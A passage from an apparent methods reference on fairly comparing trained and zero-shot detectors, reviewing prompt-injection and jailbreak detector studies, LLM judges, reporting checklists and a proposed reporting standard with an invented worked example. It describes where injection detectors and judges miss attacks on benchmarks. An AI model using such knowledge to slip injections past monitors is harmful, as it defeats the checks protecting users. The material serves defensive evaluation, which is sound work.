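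Another of Biswas's results, which doesn't depend on the threshold, shows that a low average error can hide failures on attacks. On one indirect-injection test set, the average gap between a Prompt Guard 2 model's predicted probabilities and the truth was 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so even being completely confident and wrong on all 60 would add only about 0.07 to the overall figure. In real use, where attacks are rarer, the same mistakes would affect that figure even less.

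Replacing these detectors with a language model judge might not help, because the one Biswas tested also missed injections that change how a model answers without adding harmful content.

### Distance scores

Fomin's training-free distance score classified 76.0% of prompts correctly in the leave-one-dataset-out test, 5.8 points fewer than the probe. The whole deficit comes from two datasets of indirect injections, BIPIA and LLMail (attacks in emails), where the distance score was 31 and 37 points behind. On the other 15 datasets combined, it was 2.9 points ahead. It also raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets, so the threshold Fomin used may simply have made it less likely to flag prompts in general. Testing this would require comparing the two methods at the same false-positive rate.

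Qiu and Li (2026) made a closer comparison in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*. They used labelled examples to adjust an embedding model so that malicious and harmless texts moved further apart. They then clustered each class and scored new texts by their distance to the nearest malicious and harmless cluster centres, called prototypes. They compared this method with a logistic regression on the same embeddings, trained on thousands of additional labels. The prototype method used 66–75% fewer labels in total, but it still needed about 12,000 to 16,000 on three of the datasets.

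Prototypes were more accurate than logistic regression in eight of the 12 possible ways to train on one of the four datasets and test on another. Two of the 12 had some prompts in both training and test data, and without those two, prototypes were more accurate in seven of ten. Average accuracy was 71.9% for prototypes and 70.3% for logistic regression, but most of this 1.6-point lead came from the smallest training dataset. Logistic regression trained on that dataset wrongly flagged between 72% and 91% of harmless texts from the other datasets. Across the other three training datasets, prototypes led by an average of only 0.2 points.

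Across the 12 tests, prototypes flagged 32.6% of harmless texts and missed 26.1% of malicious ones, while the classifier flagged 47.3% and missed 16.7%. The average AUROC was 0.769 for prototypes and 0.764 for the classifier, so the two methods ranked texts about equally well, and the difference in accuracy came mainly from how well their thresholds worked on new data.

### Stronger judges

*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported that general-purpose models with a very simple prompt consistently beat specialised commercial detectors. *BELLS-O* (2026) reported more mixed results. General models led on jailbreaks, two dedicated detectors led on prompt injection, and specialised classifiers matched the best general models on ordinary content moderation. Within a family of models, newer or larger versions mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching many more attacks. Claude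 Sonnet 4.6, for example, had about half the false-positive rate of Sonnet 4.5, a valuable improvement when attacks are rare.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) tested several of Google's Gemini models as judges on 770 harmless prompts from Singapore's public-service chatbots and 159 generated attacks. The published precision and recall give the following counts.

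| Detector | Type | Attacks caught, of 159 | False alarms, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | Prompted judge | 146 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Prompted judge | 138 | 30 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Language model trained for safety | 117 | 15 |
| ProtectAI | Trained text classifier | 63 | 133 |
| Prompt Guard | Trained text classifier | 25 | 37 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Prompt Guard happened to raise the same number of false alarms, so the number of attacks they caught can be compared directly. Gemini 3 Flash, the zero-shot judge, caught almost six times as many. Its prompt probably helped, because it included rules for harmless workflow instructions that resemble attacks, and Le and colleagues had deliberately put such instructions in the test. The trained classifiers had no comparable preparation for these chatbots.

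The choice between Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-safeguard depends on how common attacks are. Gemini 3 Flash, the zero-shot judge, has the higher F1 in this test, where 17% of prompts are attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 1.9% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 3.6% for gpt-oss-safeguard. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 37 false alarms from Gemini 3 Flash and 15 from gpt-oss-safeguard.

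Smaller judges can also compete with trained detectors when both face unfamiliar data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 trained detectors with two prompted judges at a 1% false-positive rate. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate the tool outputs that an AI agent reads, while BIPIA hides injections in emails, tables and answers about code. The table gives the share of injections that each judge and three of the detectors caught.

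| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard's training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were not among them, but came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of text. PIGuard had also trained on most of the attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench, though only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of the instructions it had seen and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu searched parts of its training data and found no exact copies of attacks from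 any of the three benchmarks. Familiarity with the form of the input therefore seems to have mattered more than familiarity with the attacks.

Each judge beat at least nine of the 15 trained detectors on both agent benchmarks. The judges had the advantage of seeing the user's request, which the detectors normally couldn't, and they used far more compute. But a team that chose its detector by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard and caught 2% of the injections in AgentDojo. Either judge would have caught more than half with no training.

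## How to report an unequal comparison

We can interpret PIGuard's results only because Liu checked what the detector had trained on. Readers can rarely check this themselves, so they depend on authors to report what each method used. Researchers in several fields have proposed reporting rules, and the main conferences have authors fill in checklists, but both the rules and the checklists leave gaps when comparing a supervised method with a zero-shot one.

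### Protocols from three fields

Shi and colleagues ask developers of unsupervised parsers either to tune without labels or to add a supervised baseline. For tuning without labels, they suggest choosing the settings with which the parser best predicts the text or gives the most stable results from different random starting points. Text prediction was a poor guide to choosing settings for ON-LSTM, so a developer who tunes this way may have to report a much lower score, though it is the score a user without labels would get.

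Besides a shared model and well-tuned baselines, Oliver and colleagues recommend varying the amounts of labelled and unlabelled images, and the share of unlabelled images from irrelevant classes. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise six kinds of animal while some of the unlabelled images showed vehicles. The network sometimes performed worse with unlabelled images than without them, although the researchers hadn't retuned the settings for this test. Testing only with unlabelled images of those animals would not have revealed the problem.

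If a new weak-supervision method uses any hand-made labels, Zhu and colleagues want its developers to compare it with a simple baseline that trains on the noisy labels first and then on the hand-made ones. In their experiments, this baseline matched or beat more sophisticated methods that got the same extra training, and it needed far less compute.

These rules cover labels, tuning and baselines, but not the cost of each query or the false-positive rate, which often determine whether a detector is usable.

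### Questions in current checklists

The NeurIPS conference rejects papers submitted without its checklist. Authors have to say whether the paper reports the data splits, the settings and how they chose them, error bars, and computing resources. Under the guidelines, they should also give the compute used in each run and in total, and say whether the whole project took more than the reported experiments, for example because some experiments failed.

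ACL Rolling Review, which manages peer review for major language-processing conferences, has a similar checklist. Under its guidelines, authors should report their searches for good settings, including those they stopped early, and name the dataset they used to choose the settings. They should also say whether each result is the best of several runs, an average or a single run. The checklist also covers the sizes of the training, validation and test sets, so a reader can often work out how many labels were used for tuning. But neither checklist has a question about that number, or about whether the baseline was tuned as much as the new method.

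An older language-processing checklist, examined in *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023), had separate items for the number of search trials, the range of each setting and the exact number of training and evaluation runs. The current question about the search is broader, so an author can truthfully answer "yes" without counting the trials.

Advice on equal tuning is easier to find in guidelines and textbooks. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) recommends giving a baseline the same attention as the new method. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a sample statement for papers. It gives the number of validation runs used to tune every algorithm and specifies that the final tests used fixed settings on held-out cases.

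Scientists who use machine learning in other fields can use REFORMS, a 32-item checklist that 19 researchers from computer science, social science and biomedicine agreed on. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) calls it more comprehensive than any earlier checklist, but objects that it still relies on authors to report their own work, so someone who invented the results could fill it in just as easily.

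### Whether authors comply

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, studied the checklists published with papers at EMNLP 2025, a large language-processing conference. About 45% of main-track authors' explanations for "no" answers were missing or had ten words or fewer. In 281 of the 1,809 checklists (15.5%), authors answered "no" to a general question and then "yes" to a follow-up that assumed a "yes" to the first. The paper's abstract gives the rate of such contradictions as only 6%, but the detailed counts support the higher figure.

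Authors answered questions about experiments better than most others. They often answered "yes", gave better explanations when they answered "no", and contradicted themselves in only 2.8% of the checklists. However, Jinnath and Zhao didn't check the "yes" answers against the papers. Word counts are also a crude measure of an explanation's quality, since a short explanation can be adequate.

Tuning looks worse in reviews of the papers themselves. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024) found that only 13 of 47 studies reported settings and tuned them for every model they compared. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Approaches for Detecting Deceptive Activities* (2024) found that 13 of 36 did. Another 11 tuned some models but not others, and the remaining 12 gave too little detail to tell.

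Baselines seem to get the least attention. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 73% of papers discussed tuning the proposed model, but details of baseline tuning were largely missing. Researchers may have tuned their baselines without reporting it, but readers can't distinguish those baselines from ones left at their default settings.

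Conferences have begun to press authors for fuller reporting. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, and warned that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which authors state how to reproduce each table and figure, and an AI agent then runs the submitted code where it can and compares the output with the paper. This could catch a wrong number, but it would miss tuning trials that authors left out of the code.

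### A proposed standard

The following standard is this reference's own proposal, and no conference has adopted it. It combines the rules above with norms for problems that arise when comparing detectors.

| Norm | Error it prevents | Cost | When to drop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every label by use | Calling a tuned method label-free | A log kept during development | Never for the total; the breakdown is optional if all methods used the same labels in the same way |
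| Train a supervised baseline on all the labels its rival used | Leaving out a simpler method that does better | At least one more trained model | The rival used no task labels |
| Give equal trials, or plot score against trials | Crediting a method with gains from tuning | More tuning of the baseline | The method with fewer trials won |
| Show the label curve and the crossover | Treating a result at one budget as general | Extra training runs on smaller sets | The task fixes the number of labels |
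| Test on unseen datasets | Mistaking familiarity with a source for skill at the task | More labelled datasets, and a training run for each | Users will train on labels from the source where they will use the method |
| Compare detectors at the same false-positive rate | Mistaking a looser threshold for a better detector | Many known negative cases | Users need only a ranking |
| State the cost per query | Hiding a gain that came from extra compute | A record of tokens and model calls | Both methods add almost nothing to the cost of the original answer |
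| Mark anything selected on test data | Reporting luck as accuracy | A note beside the result | Never |

Authors should report separate counts of the labeled examples used for fitting parameters, for choosing settings, for setting thresholds and in prompts. An example used twice counts once in the total, so 50 labeled examples used to choose both a prompt and a threshold make a label budget of 50. If settings came from an earlier paper, the authors should say which data were used to choose those settings. They should also say when nobody outside the developer knows whether the pretraining data contained labels for the task.

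Researchers have to tune a supervised baseline within the same label budget as the method they compare it with, or the baseline will use more labels. If the other method used no labels, a supervised result can still show how much accuracy labels could add, but the paper should call that result a ceiling, as Canavan and colleagues do.

A team that can run only ten trials for the baseline can limit its new method to ten as well. If one method takes far more compute per trial than the other, plotting score against compute is more informative than matching the number of trials. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* similarly suggests comparing a new tuning algorithm with random search given two, four or ten times as much effort.

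The label curve needs no extra labels, because the smaller training sets can be drawn from the largest one. If training compute is proportional to the number of labels, runs on a half, a quarter and an eighth of the data together use 87.5% as much compute as the full run. Repeating each run with different random draws multiplies the compute, but researchers should repeat the experiment behind their main result anyway.

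For unseen datasets, researchers have to choose the layer, prompt and threshold before they look at the results. Fomin didn't do this for the layer.

Low false-positive rates take a lot of data to estimate precisely. If a threshold flags ten of 1,000 negative cases, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be between 0.5% and 1.8%. When a judge returns only a verdict, researchers can adjust the other detector's threshold to match the judge's false-positive rate, as Fomin did.

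The cost per query should include token counts as well as a price, since prices change.

### Settings selected on test data

The last norm is the easiest to follow, and a recent experiment shows when breaking it matters. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight models on each of five image and language benchmarks. In each of 30 runs, they tried 30 random hyperparameter settings for every model. They then chose one setting by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the test scores.

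Choosing on the test set raised a model's average accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. When only one model had this advantage, it overtook a better one in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Only two models overtook a competitor when every model had the advantage, and both had been so close to that competitor that ordinary variation between runs could have reversed their order.

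A ranking can therefore stay correct when methods are tuned on the test set, provided each gets the same amount of tuning, although the scores will still be too high. Fregonara and colleagues don't want to normalize the practice, but they ask researchers who do it to say so. Their result probably doesn't extend to comparing a zero-shot method that had 100 prompts tried on the test set with a probe that had two settings tried. They also point out that a search that learns from earlier trials could inflate scores more than their random search did.

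Choosing a baseline by its test results can make a comparison more convincing if the baseline still loses. Chauhan and colleagues chose the best label-free score this way, which favoured the label-free method, and it still lost. Such a paper should include a note on which method the selection helped.

### The burden on small groups

A large company can tune ten baselines on 18 datasets, but a student with one graphics processor can't. If reviewers required papers to meet every norm in full, they might reject careful work by small groups while still accepting careless work from well-funded ones.

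Much of the standard requires only record-keeping. A student can count labels, state the cost per query and mark settings chosen on the test set without running anything new. Dodge and colleagues showed that score can be plotted against the number of trials using existing results. For probes and other small classifiers, the supervised baseline and the label curve may take minutes to run.

Labels are often the larger expense. If a doctor charges $10 per answer, a test set of 1,000 answers costs $10,000, twice as much as 500 training labels. The standard doesn't add to that cost unless the authors want to claim that their result holds on new data, which requires a second dataset. If they can't afford one, they can limit the claim to the first.

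Tuning the baselines takes more work. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* notes that it can take days or weeks when there are many baselines and datasets. A small group can run fewer trials for every method, or test fewer baselines and explain the choice. With very few trials, though, it may be comparing two badly tuned methods.

Both NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review accept a "no" with a good reason. One reason NeurIPS suggests is that error bars would take too much computing. But reviewers may prefer a "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a finding from *Reproducibility in NLP*, based on 10,405 submissions, that papers with more "yes" answers had higher acceptance rates. Better papers may have had more to report, so this doesn't prove that honest answers hurt a paper's chances. It is still a reason for reviewers to judge whether a missing experiment affects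 the paper's claim rather than count the gaps.

Software may reduce the work of reporting. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested a language model that checked 234 volunteered papers against the NeurIPS requirements. Such a tool can detect that a paper doesn't mention how the baseline was tuned, but it can't verify from the text alone that the reported trials took place.

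### A completed table

The table below applies the standard to the invented detector and probe, with more invented details. A doctor labels answers at $10 each, both methods use the same language model, and the test set has 1,000 answers, half of them wrong. Scores for tuned and trained methods are averages over ten random draws of the labels. The detection rates assume that the scores each method gives to right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread.

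| | Detector, untuned | Detector, 50 labels | Detector, 500 labels | Probe, 50 labels | Probe, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 400 |
| Labels for tuning | 0 | 50 | 500 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of labels | $0 | $500 | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Tuning trials | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Access to the model | Text | Text | Text | Activations | Activations |
| Cost per query | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents |
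| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Wrong answers caught at a 10% false-positive rate | 36% | 41% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| Selected on test data | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Result on unseen datasets | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The researchers set each threshold using the test set's labels, so they had to disclose this. They did the same for all five versions, which makes comparing those versions with each other reasonable. A user would need separate labels to set a threshold.

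The table supports these three claims:

1. "With 500 labels and 20 tuning trials each, the probe had a higher AUROC than the detector." The lead is six points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, its 95% interval runs from about two points to ten.
2. "With 50 labels each, we found no clear difference." The detector's one-point lead is well within the uncertainty of a test set this size.
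3. "For users who can read the model's activations, replacing the untuned detector with a probe trained on $5,000 of labels raised the share of wrong answers caught from 36% to 55%, at a 10% false-positive rate." This describes the whole purchase. The same labels would have raised the detector's share to 42%, so the probe alone doesn't account for all of the gain.

Testing one probe and one zero-shot detector on answers from one hospital doesn't support the claim that "trained probes detect wrong answers better than zero-shot methods". Stacey and colleagues found that a probe's lead can disappear on other datasets. Even to claim that this probe beats this detector at a second hospital, the researchers would need to label answers there and test both methods on them without changing their settings.
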